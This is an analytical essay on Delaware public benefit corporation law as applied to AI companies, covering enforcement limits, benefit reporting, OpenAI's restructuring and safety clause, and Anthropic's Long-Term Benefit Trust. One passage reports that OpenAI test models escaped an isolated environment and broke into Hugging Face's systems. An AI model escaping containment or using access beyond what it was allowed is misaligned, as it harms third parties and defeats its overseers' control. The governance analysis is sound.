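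Yosifon's account needs qualifying because shareholders can still vote out a board whose idea of the public good costs them too much, unless the company's voting arrangements prevent it. The statute weakens their position in court but doesn't reduce their voting power. The directors of a PBC with ordinary profit-seeking investors might therefore have broad legal freedom but be afraid to use it.

### Does the form put humanity first?

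Delaware's statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance three interests, one of which is shareholders' financial interests. A board that gave shareholders' interests no weight would ignore this requirement as much as a board that gave no weight to the public. Supporters and critics alike sometimes describe benefit corporations as putting the public first. Kimbrell, in an article in the *Kansas Law Review*, called the form "one that places social benefit above profit", which does not fit Delaware's statute.

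PBC directors must inform themselves about the public's interests and weigh them. An AI company's board would violate section 365(a) if it released a model without asking whether the model could hurt anyone. But a board that studied the danger, discussed it honestly and released the model for the revenue would probably have done its duty. Investors also learn little in advance about how a board will make such choices. Yosifon cites Dorff's study of several listed PBCs' securities filings, which found that none of the companies gave meaningful details of how its board would balance profit against its public purpose.

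A company that wants humanity's interests to prevail has to add a provision to the standard public benefit corporation form, as OpenAI did with a charter clause on safety and security.

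## Who can enforce the public benefit, and has anyone done so?

Only shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware company's public benefit, so the members of the public it is meant to help cannot. No reported Delaware decision comes from a suit brought to enforce one.

Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code prevents the public from enforcing the benefit. It says that the benefit provisions give directors no duty to anyone who has an interest in the named benefit or whom the company's conduct affects. Suppose a PBC's charter names the safe development of AI, and the company releases a model that can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply. Residents might sue the company for their injuries, as they might sue any company, but they could not ask a court to find that the board failed to weigh their safety. The PBC statute does not assign a regulator to bring that claim for them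 either. The attorneys general of Delaware and California do oversee OpenAI, but Delaware News (2025) traces that role to the company's origins as a nonprofit.

### How much stock does it take to sue?

In an ordinary company, a shareholder with a single share can bring a derivative suit. But under Section 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

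The two tests are the same for companies worth up to $100 million, since 2% of $100 million is $2 million. Above that, the gap between them grows quickly.

| Value of the company | Stake needed if private | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million |
| $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $2 million |

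At a valuation of $965 billion, listing lowers the stake needed to sue from $19.3 billion to $2 million. While the company is private, an engineer with $50 million of its stock would need 385 colleagues with equal holdings to join the suit, so in practice only founders and the largest investors could sue. Once the company is listed, a charity that worries about AI could buy enough shares to sue. But a derivative plaintiff must also have owned stock at the time of the wrong, so a charity that bought its shares the day after a reckless release could not challenge that release.

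Until 2020 the section covered only derivative suits, so a small shareholder could have argued that a direct suit required no minimum stake. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* extended the requirement to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

The bar applies only to claims about balancing. A shareholder with one share could presumably still sue a director who sold the company's chips cheaply to the director's own start-up. Yosifon doubts that shareholders have any derivative claims outside section 367, reasoning that the balancing requirement sets out everything that PBC directors are supposed to do. That seems too broad, because the rest of Delaware's corporate law still applies to PBCs, and it prohibited directors from looting their companies long before the balancing requirement existed.

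### What could a winning shareholder get?

A derivative suit over neglect of the public benefit would probably not produce a money award. Such a suit recovers what the company has lost, and a board that neglects the public to sell more software has usually made the company richer. If releasing a dangerous model early brings in $2 billion, the directors have no loss to repay unless losses from injury claims or departing customers later exceed that gain.

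Section 365(c) removes most of the remaining liability risk. If directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance the required interests does not count as bad faith, which an exculpation clause would not cover. Such directors could therefore rely on an exculpation clause, if the charter has one, even if they never considered the public. The same rule applies when the company decides whether it may pay a director's legal bills. A company can waive this protection in its charter, which would be one way to show that it meant its promise.

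Yosifon thinks the protection may also cover claims that a board failed to oversee the company. If an ordinary company's directors never set up any system for hearing about safety tests, shareholders might claim damages for bad faith. PBC directors facing the same claim could answer that keeping track of dangers to the public is part of balancing, and that section 365(c) covers it. But exculpation separately excludes intentional misconduct and knowing violations of the law, and section 365(c) does not change those exclusions. Directors who knew that the company was breaking a safety law could not use the balancing requirement as a defense.

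Shareholders can still ask a judge for an order, but they would first have to overcome the safe harbour. If they showed that the board had approved a model's release without reading its test results, the natural remedy would be to stop the release until the directors had read them. The board could then briefly review the results, write down its reasons and go ahead. Even a short delay might matter if the results changed a few directors' minds. An order after the release would achieve much less, especially if the company had published the model's weights and thousands of people had already copied them.

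States that follow the model legislation drafted for B Lab allow a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) explains that directors and officers owe no damages for failing to pursue or create the general public benefit. Of the groups whose interests directors must consider, the model act lets only shareholders sue, and its later version requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares. A customer cannot sue even if the company admits it never published the report the law requires.

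### The benefit report

To enforce a public benefit, shareholders need to know how well the company is promoting it. Section 366 requires a Delaware PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the results.

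The board picks both the objectives and the standards. An AI company could set a goal of publishing ten safety papers, publish twelve, and report success without mentioning that its model is dangerous. The company does not have to make the statement public or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it.

The model act is stricter on paper than Delaware's law. Each year, companies must report on their performance against a third party's standard, and post the report on their website or give it free to anyone who asks. The report must also describe anything that hindered the public benefit. But nobody has to audit it, and most states dropped the model act's requirement to file a copy with the government. B Lab thought Delaware's version too flexible and opposed it.

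In July 2014, Murray looked for the required reports of all 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Twenty-three had closed, merged or become inactive. Of the remaining 100, eight had a report, while he had expected between 30% and 60% to comply. He found websites for 76 of the companies and searched every page. He wrote to the other 24, and the two that replied said they had no report.

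These were small and very young companies, and some were probably barely trading. One founder explained that her company was still in pilot mode and had no revenue, apparently unaware that the law makes no exception for that. But a larger study, Wilburn and Wilburn's *Benefit Corporations* (2019), suggests that the problem was not confined to the first few years. It examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. The excellent reports came from companies that B Lab had certified, or that had cared about social responsibility before they became benefit corporations.

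David Lucas, a management professor at Syracuse University, studied Minnesota because he considered it the only state that effectively enforces reporting. According to Connor (2023), in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, Lucas ran a computer analysis of every report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed between 2016 and 2022. Companies with B Lab's certification wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, and then by the rest. The length of a report is a weak measure of its honesty, and a weaker one of public benefit. Still, Minnesota's experience suggests that companies report when a state official checks, and the model act's private lawsuits have produced nothing comparable.

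None of these studies systematically covers reports by Delaware PBCs. Those companies need only send their reports to shareholders, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company reported privately or never reported.

### The investors who hold the right to sue

Most shareholders with enough stock to sue bought it to make money. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found 295 Delaware PBCs, including MPower, that received outside investment between 2013 and 2019, raising more than $2.5 billion in 707 rounds. They could identify the investors in about half of the rounds, and these were much like the investors in other start-ups. Nine of the top ten investors, ranked by the size of the rounds they joined, were conventional profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

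PBCs raised smaller funding rounds than ordinary start-ups backed by the same investors. The median round was $2 million for PBCs and $2.9 million for ordinary start-ups, and among later-stage companies the medians were $5 million and $21 million. Investors may have been wary of the form, or the companies that chose it may have needed less money, but the study's data could not distinguish between these explanations.

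A venture capital firm has no obvious reason to pay lawyers to make one of its companies earn less, and it owes duties to its own investors. Section 367 therefore gives the only legal power to enforce the public benefit to stockholders, the group least likely to use it on the public's behalf.

Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found that none of the 19 PBCs listed by the end of 2023 had a charter that made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. His count leaves out shell companies that had yet to buy a business. He also matched 17 of the PBCs with 340 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size and time on the market, and found that the PBCs had as many provisions to limit shareholder lawsuits as the ordinary companies did.

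It is unsurprising, then, that when Yosifon wrote in 2025, no court had published an opinion on the duties of these companies' directors, though the form was fourteen years old and thousands of companies had adopted it. The MPower suit, decided later, was about price. The lack of lawsuits is little evidence that boards balance interests well, because lawsuits would probably be just as rare if boards ignored the public altogether, given who may sue and what they could win.

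### Leaving the form

Since the 2020 amendments, investors who control a majority of the votes have normally been able to end the balancing requirement, so they need not argue with the board about how it balances. The amendments also repealed the two-thirds vote that a PBC had needed to merge into a company without a public benefit or to delete a charter promise of stricter reporting. In *The Value of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon ask what the form is worth to a company when its shareholders can abandon it so easily.

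In 2023 Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation with the stated purpose of having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law required it to assess that impact every year and publish the result. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. The evidence is good because it comes from the Nevada secretary of state's records, which CNBC reported on the following year and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised. The people xAI had promised to benefit had no vote on the change, and most of them could not have known about it until long afterwards.

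A charter can make it harder for a company to give up its public benefit status by requiring a two-thirds vote, which lets holders of just over a third of the votes block the change. Dammann found such a clause in only four of the 19 listed companies' charters. Most of the other companies' lawyers knew how to write one, since 13 of those 15 charters required a supermajority to change something else.

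Nine of the 19 had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep the founders in control. This protects the mission while the founders believe in it, but makes it very easy to drop if they stop. Anthropic relies on a different safeguard, a trust with power over its board, although a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the trustees, as Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*.

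Dammann is fairly optimistic. He counts 16 of the 19 companies as having at least one meaningful sign of commitment, whether a supermajority clause, unequal voting rights or B Lab's certification. He also found that companies whose law firms had handled earlier PBC listings were more likely to have protective clauses. From this he concludes that PBCs are still experimenting and that legislators should wait before tightening the law. The finding about law firms supports his conclusion, but the count of 16 is generous. Certification reflects how a company behaved when B Lab examined it and does not bind the company afterwards. Only a supermajority clause would stop a determined founder and a bare majority of investors from dropping PBC status together, and 15 of the 19 companies had no such clause.

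### Suing over false promises

A company that exaggerates its good works may also face lawsuits that do not depend on section 367. Under federal securities law, investors can recover losses if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important to the value of their shares. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, without owning any shares. Many states also let consumers sue.

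Such cases depend heavily on how the promise is worded. If an AI company says it tested whether a model could help attackers but ran no such test, the statement is provably false. If the company says it cares deeply about humanity, a judge will probably treat that as puffery, a claim too vague for anyone to rely on. A PBC can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, and Dorff's finding that listed PBCs disclose almost nothing about how they balance competing interests suggests that many have realized this.

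Shareholders might also be able to sue over a dishonest benefit report. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information may breach their duties even when they are not asking for a vote. A shareholder might argue that a suit over the report concerns honesty rather than how directors balance interests, so the 2% ownership requirement does not apply. No court seems to have decided this.

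All these claims are for lying, so a board that favoured profit in every decision and described those decisions accurately would not be liable under them, however little the public gained.

### Does the form work without lawsuits?

Defenders of the public benefit corporation do not expect much from lawsuits. They say the form works by giving directors legal cover and helping the company attract staff and customers. B Lab's *Benefit Corporations* says the form gives directors and officers legal protection to pursue a mission. *A Strong First Step* (2026) adds that boards which take their balancing duties seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. Critics worry about boards that do not take those duties seriously.

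The claim about legal cover is the best supported, because it follows from the statute and the MPower court applied the safe harbour as written. But it establishes only that the law allows directors to act for the public, not whether they do so.

The evidence on staff and customers is thinner. Dammann cites several studies in which job applicants preferred employers with a good social record. He also cites a survey in which 65% of people said they intended to buy sustainable products, but only 26% said they did. These findings concern a company's reputation, which an ordinary corporation can earn just as well, so they do not isolate any effect of the legal form.

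Dorff and colleagues found that PBCs selling to consumers raised about $13.7 million each on average, roughly twice as much as other PBCs. Investors may have thought the PBC label would attract customers who care about the mission, or customers who could not tell whether the company was sincere about it. The researchers acknowledge that the data fit both explanations, and they suspect that the legal form was a minor factor in most investors' decisions.

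Dammann came closest to testing conduct directly by comparing listed companies' ESG ratings, which are outside agencies' scores for environmental, social and governance performance. PBCs scored about the same as ordinary companies. The sample is tiny and the ratings are crude, so this does not prove that the form changes nothing, but it does put the burden of proof on those who say it changes a lot.

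Concern for its reputation can restrain a company only if somebody is watching. Most of the benefit corporations studied had published no report, and the press didn't notice until the next year that xAI had dropped its public benefit status. An AI company's employees are probably better placed to watch it than its customers are, because they see decisions as they happen and the most skilled can leave for a rival. Pressure from employees may be the most promising version of the defenders' argument, but none of this research tested it.

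### The same weakness protects generous directors

Shareholders who think a board has given too much to the public face the same obstacles as those who think it has given too little. An investor with $10 billion of stock in a private company worth $965 billion could not sue solely over how the board balanced profit against other interests.

Section 365(c)'s shield against damages protects generous directors more than greedy ones, although critics cite it as proof that the public benefit is toothless. Suppose a PBC's board holds back the dangerous model for six months, costing the company $2 billion, and forgets to consider the shareholders' money. The board has failed in its duty to balance, and this time the company has a real loss that a derivative suit could try to recover. In an ordinary company, directors who knowingly sacrificed that sum for outsiders might have to pay damages for bad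 faith. The PBC's directors would owe nothing if they had no conflict of interest and the charter contained an exculpation clause.

A judge could still block a planned sacrifice, such as a pledge of future profits, if the board approved it without considering the cost to shareholders. Directors who held back a model for humanity's sake would be much more likely to lose their seats than their own money, because shareholders can still vote them out.

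## What has OpenAI bound its directors to do?

OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety or security issues. On every other matter, they balance the same three interests as the directors of any Delaware PBC. Investors also have less power over them than over most boards, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director. These terms exist because OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the charity keep control.

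### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. It soon needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit limited liability company, which allowed Microsoft to invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors controlled the new company and, according to Fried and Reiter, appear to have been obligated only to carry out the nonprofit's mission.

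OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. It also capped their returns at a multiple of what they had invested, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. Under a cap of 20 times, for example, if a $1 billion investment earned $100 billion, the investor would receive $20 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $80 billion.

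In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace this company with a PBC that had no profit cap. The nonprofit would keep a large stake but lose control, and would run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter think one motive was that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. A former OpenAI employee and several public-interest lawyers campaigned against the plan. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they argued that control over the technology was part of the nonprofit's charitable purpose, so giving it up would breach its duty to the public.

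OpenAI changed course in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) promised that the nonprofit would control the PBC and that both would have the same mission. It still planned to remove the profit cap. Not For Private Gain argued in response that control was not enough. The old company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, but a PBC's directors have no duty to do so unless the charter adds one. The final terms of 28 October 2025 added that duty only for safety and security issues.

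| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security issues |
| What control does the nonprofit have? | It runs the business | None | It appoints the PBC's directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Is there a cap on investors' returns? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's stake? | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

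Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) gives the figures for the nonprofit's stake. The warrant entitles the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Microsoft owns 27% of the PBC, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%.

### What the charter requires

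Under Article III of the PBC's charter, the company's public benefit, called the Mission, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. The company "may" also support the safe development of the technology, but the article doesn't require it to.

OpenAI's directors take their duties from its charter, not its tax filings, so rewording the mission statement in those filings has little legal effect. The company changed that statement six times in nine filings and had removed every reference to safety by 2025 (Fortune, 2026), which some critics see as a retreat from safety. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Fried's view that dropping the word "safely" is "not that consequential", since the attorneys general still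 require a focus on safety.

The next paragraph of Article III contains the safety clause. On safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", the board "must solely consider the Mission". It has to disregard stockholders' financial interests and every other interest.

In the earlier example of a dangerous model, a six-month delay would cost shareholders $2 billion, prevent $5 billion of harm and hold up medical research worth $1 billion. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' $2 billion loss. If they counted only the effects on humanity, the delay would have a net benefit of $4 billion.

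The Mission is broader than safety, however. If the same directors valued the delayed research at $6 billion and considered only the Mission, they would release the model. They could also argue that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals.

Revenue can re-enter the decision in a similar way. On safety issues, OpenAI's directors cannot count shareholders' gains, but they might argue that the company needs income to pay for research that serves humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The board may pursue profit on these issues only as a means to helping humanity, which is the reverse of the rule for an ordinary board. A judge would struggle to distinguish a director who sincerely reasons this way from one who wants the shares to rise.

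An investor might also argue that a charter cannot do this, because section 365(a) requires every PBC board to balance three interests and makes no exception for safety. The drafters seem to have prepared for this objection. The clause describes the board as "having considered the appropriate balance" of the relevant factors, as if it had done the balancing once, in advance. The attorneys general also describe the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which allows a charter to alter the board's usual authority. These answers are reasonable, but no Delaware court has yet tested them. The MPower decision concerned the ordinary balancing duty.

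### Who decides what counts as a safety issue?

The safety clause in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does or decides, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. Under it, once the committee takes up the release of a model, the PBC's directors must ignore what a delay would cost shareholders.

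In other cases the board has to decide for itself whether something is a safety issue, and that decision may determine the outcome. Suppose a state proposes mandatory outside testing of new models, which would cost OpenAI $2 billion. The directors may consider that cost to shareholders if lobbying against the bill is ordinary business, but not if it is a safety issue. Not For Private Gain criticises the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying.

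Fried and Reiter expect the clause to apply widely because many AI projects raise safety questions, so they think directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. The wording supports this reading, but directors who want to consider profit have equally good reason to read it narrowly. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

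### The protection for directors

Under the same paragraph of the charter, directors meet their fiduciary duties if they consider only the Mission on safety issues. Neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for complying with the rule or helping others to comply. The clause does not repeat the conditions of the statutory safe harbour, but a judge might well find that directors who had read nothing about a model had not considered the Mission.

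The safety clause does not protect a director who puts the share price first in a safety decision. In practice, that director's legal risk would still be fairly low. The charter contains an exculpation clause, and section 365(c) makes it easier for PBC directors with no conflict of interest to rely on such a clause. An investor might also need 2% of the shares to sue. That would have cost about $10 billion in October 2025, when the Foundation's stake implied that the company was worth about $500 billion. The investor could reply, in an argument that is also untested, that the safety clause replaces balancing and that the 2% rule applies only to suits about balancing.

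### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and also let it remove any of them. Investors can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors might use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. Fried and Reiter think it has "little bite" because the Foundation can choose the replacements. This is probably right as long as the Foundation is willing to keep appointing people whom investors dislike.

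The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit, sell the company or create other shares that vote on directors. Investors therefore cannot abandon the mission by themselves, whereas a simple majority of shareholders could at a standard PBC.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the PBC board's meetings but cannot join the board. The committee's veto comes from a contract between the Foundation and the PBC, and its other powers come from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish both documents, because outsiders cannot tell from the attorneys general's summary which decisions need the committee's approval.

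When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. If the Foundation had considered dismissing the PBC's directors for neglecting safety, seven of its eight directors would have been deciding whether to dismiss themselves. They owe the Foundation loyalty to the mission alone, but at the PBC they must also weigh shareholders' financial interests on most matters. The California agreement requires them to take annual training on the difference.

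The Foundation's own wealth poses a subtler problem, because its warrant pays out only if the PBC's shares rise tenfold. From the October 2025 value, that would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The safety clause bars the PBC's directors from counting stockholders' gains, including the Foundation's. But the Foundation's directors might persuade themselves that a richer charity could do more for humanity.

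### Why two attorneys general could set conditions

Nonprofit law gives the attorneys general power over OpenAI. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or scattered to protect themselves in court, so the state's attorney general acts for them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on a state law under which he supervises charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California.

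The PBC statute gives neither official this role. If OpenAI had begun as a PBC with the same mission, the officials could not have used charity law to negotiate over its charter. Their authority over the PBC still comes mainly through the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

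Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. A year later she and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions that included the safety clause and the Foundation's powers. The California agreement also has terms that help the state to check on the company:

- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware's PBC statute does not require.
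- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.
- Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, though the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.

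A notice period gives the state time to go to court, though not a veto. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Humanity therefore has a representative with legal powers at OpenAI, which it lacks at a standard PBC. The representative is a state official with many other duties, and future officeholders may be less interested in AI than Bonta or Jennings.

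The attorneys general also required the PBC to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to assist a rival in some circumstances. This promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its charter in the legal sense.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and contributed $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued Sam Altman, its chief executive, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and OpenAI in federal court in California. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

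After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) gave the time limit as three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult.

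The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that they also did not reach the claim against Microsoft or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

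The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's new structure is lawful, though it is sometimes read that way. The court did not interpret the balancing requirement or the safety clause. Even a win for Musk on the merits might have revealed little about the duties of PBC directors, because his claims concerned a charity's obligations and he filed them 14 months before OpenAI Group PBC existed.

Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted.

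### Is the Foundation's control real?

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Kolter's testimony also counts against it. But Kolter did not explain why the committee had asked for the two delays, and we can infer little from them about what the committee would do if a delay cost billions of dollars.

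Jennings defended the agreement, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". Delaware senator Chris Coons, in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), praised it for keeping a nonprofit in charge while leaving the company free to compete. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain take a position between these defenders and Weissman. They consider the terms a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a serious loss compared with the 2019 structure, under which the mission came first in every decision. They also regret that Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, because the exclusion would have let the nonprofit decide not to commercialise AGI at all.

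Fried and Reiter criticise the terms from the investors' side. They argue that a PBC's duties hardly constrain the Foundation's directors, who answer to no investor and could destroy the company's value without making anyone safer. Their argument is compatible with Weissman's complaint, because the charter gives a small group great freedom to put humanity first, and its effect depends on whether they want to use that freedom.

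Critics gained a more specific worry in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. The company paused testing after the models crashed an internal server, then repaired the server and resumed on 7 July.

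The campaigners ask whether the company put its mission first and whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. Neither answer is public. The safety clause binds directors, but employees seem to have made the decisions that led to the break-in. Directors could obey the clause in every vote and still miss most of the choices that matter. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it had its own staff. This criticism is stronger than Weissman's because it would apply even if every director were sincere.

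In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, to its board and safety committee. He will be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The attorneys general had required that by late October a second director serve only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's version of the condition. California's version refers to a "current" director, so on a strict reading it might require someone already on both boards to leave the PBC's.

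OpenAI reportedly plans to offer shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A stock exchange listing would not by itself remove the safety clause or the Class N shares, and it would make suits over balancing easier to bring. But new investors may dislike terms that let directors ignore them. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure depressed the share price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California would have to consent to any release from its agreement, but the Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N shares and the control they carry.

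## What has Anthropic bound its directors to do?

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's interests in every decision, including those about safety. The company appears to have no equivalent of OpenAI's safety clause, which forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety issues. Instead, it relies mainly on having trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic elect a majority of the board, though the trustees need other people's consent to fill the seat that gives them that majority.

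### The public benefit in the charter

Anthropic's 2021 charter defined its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions end this statement with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, obtained the documents from the State of Delaware, and the programmer Willison (2026) quoted both wordings on his blog.

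The change slightly helps a cautious board. Withholding a powerful model is hard to describe as technological improvement, but directors could well believe that it serves humanity in the long term. Neither version specifies how much profit the company should give up for this benefit.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, uses almost the same wording. On the cover, the company tells investors it is "required to balance" the three interests in section 365(a), and it mentions no exception for safety. Detailed readings of earlier charters mention none either. Stein-Perlman examined the 2024 version in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, and the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the September 2026 version in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

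In the earlier example of a dangerous model, Anthropic's directors would have to weigh the $2 billion that a six-month delay would cost shareholders. If they released the model to avoid that loss, they would probably have done their duty, while OpenAI's directors would have broken their charter by doing the same.

One advantage of Anthropic's rule is that its directors never have to decide whether something counts as a safety issue. Another is that their legal protection is better tested, because the court in MPower applied the safe harbour to ordinary balancing.

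### Why Anthropic added a trust

In its 2023 account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic described the PBC form as useful but insufficient, because it permits directors to balance the public's interests with shareholders' but does not make them accountable to the public. The usual pressures on directors all favour shareholders, and companies often add to them by paying directors in stock. Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unprecedented scale before laws caught up.

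Anthropic wanted the trustees for "extreme events". For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. The company did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday business, where it thought safety and commercial success usually went together.

The Trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five. One of them, Paul Christiano, has since left and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

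Unlike most trusts, which benefit particular people, this one serves a purpose, which matches the company's. Its designers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and a commitment to the people it affects. The trustees therefore have a duty of balance, as the directors do, and would arguably be misusing their powers if they dismissed directors for giving profit any weight. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have a legal duty to put humanity first, whereas directors of the OpenAI Foundation owe loyalty to the mission alone.

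Anthropic's trustees also have fewer ways to act than the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release. The trustees can ask the company for information, and they receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But if they object to the board's actions, their main remedy is to change the directors.

The Trust, which Anthropic created to hold its directors to account, probably could not sue them for failing to balance the public's interests against shareholders'. On the face of section 367, a shareholder has needed $2 million of stock to bring that claim since Anthropic's listing, and the Trust owns a single share with no economic rights.

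### Who fills the seven seats?

In 2023 the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors and was due to elect a majority later. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust had the right to fill four. One of those four was empty because a director had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors from the Trust and three from shareholders, so the Trust's directors were not a majority of those serving. As loops points out, the charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote if the board was tied.

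The October filing set out a new arrangement for the company's life on the stock market. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, describes how people come to sit on the board:

| Seats | Who elects the director | Who else must consent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | Nobody |
| 3 | Shareholders in a general vote, which the founders control | Nobody |
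| 1 | The Trust | The board's nominating committee |

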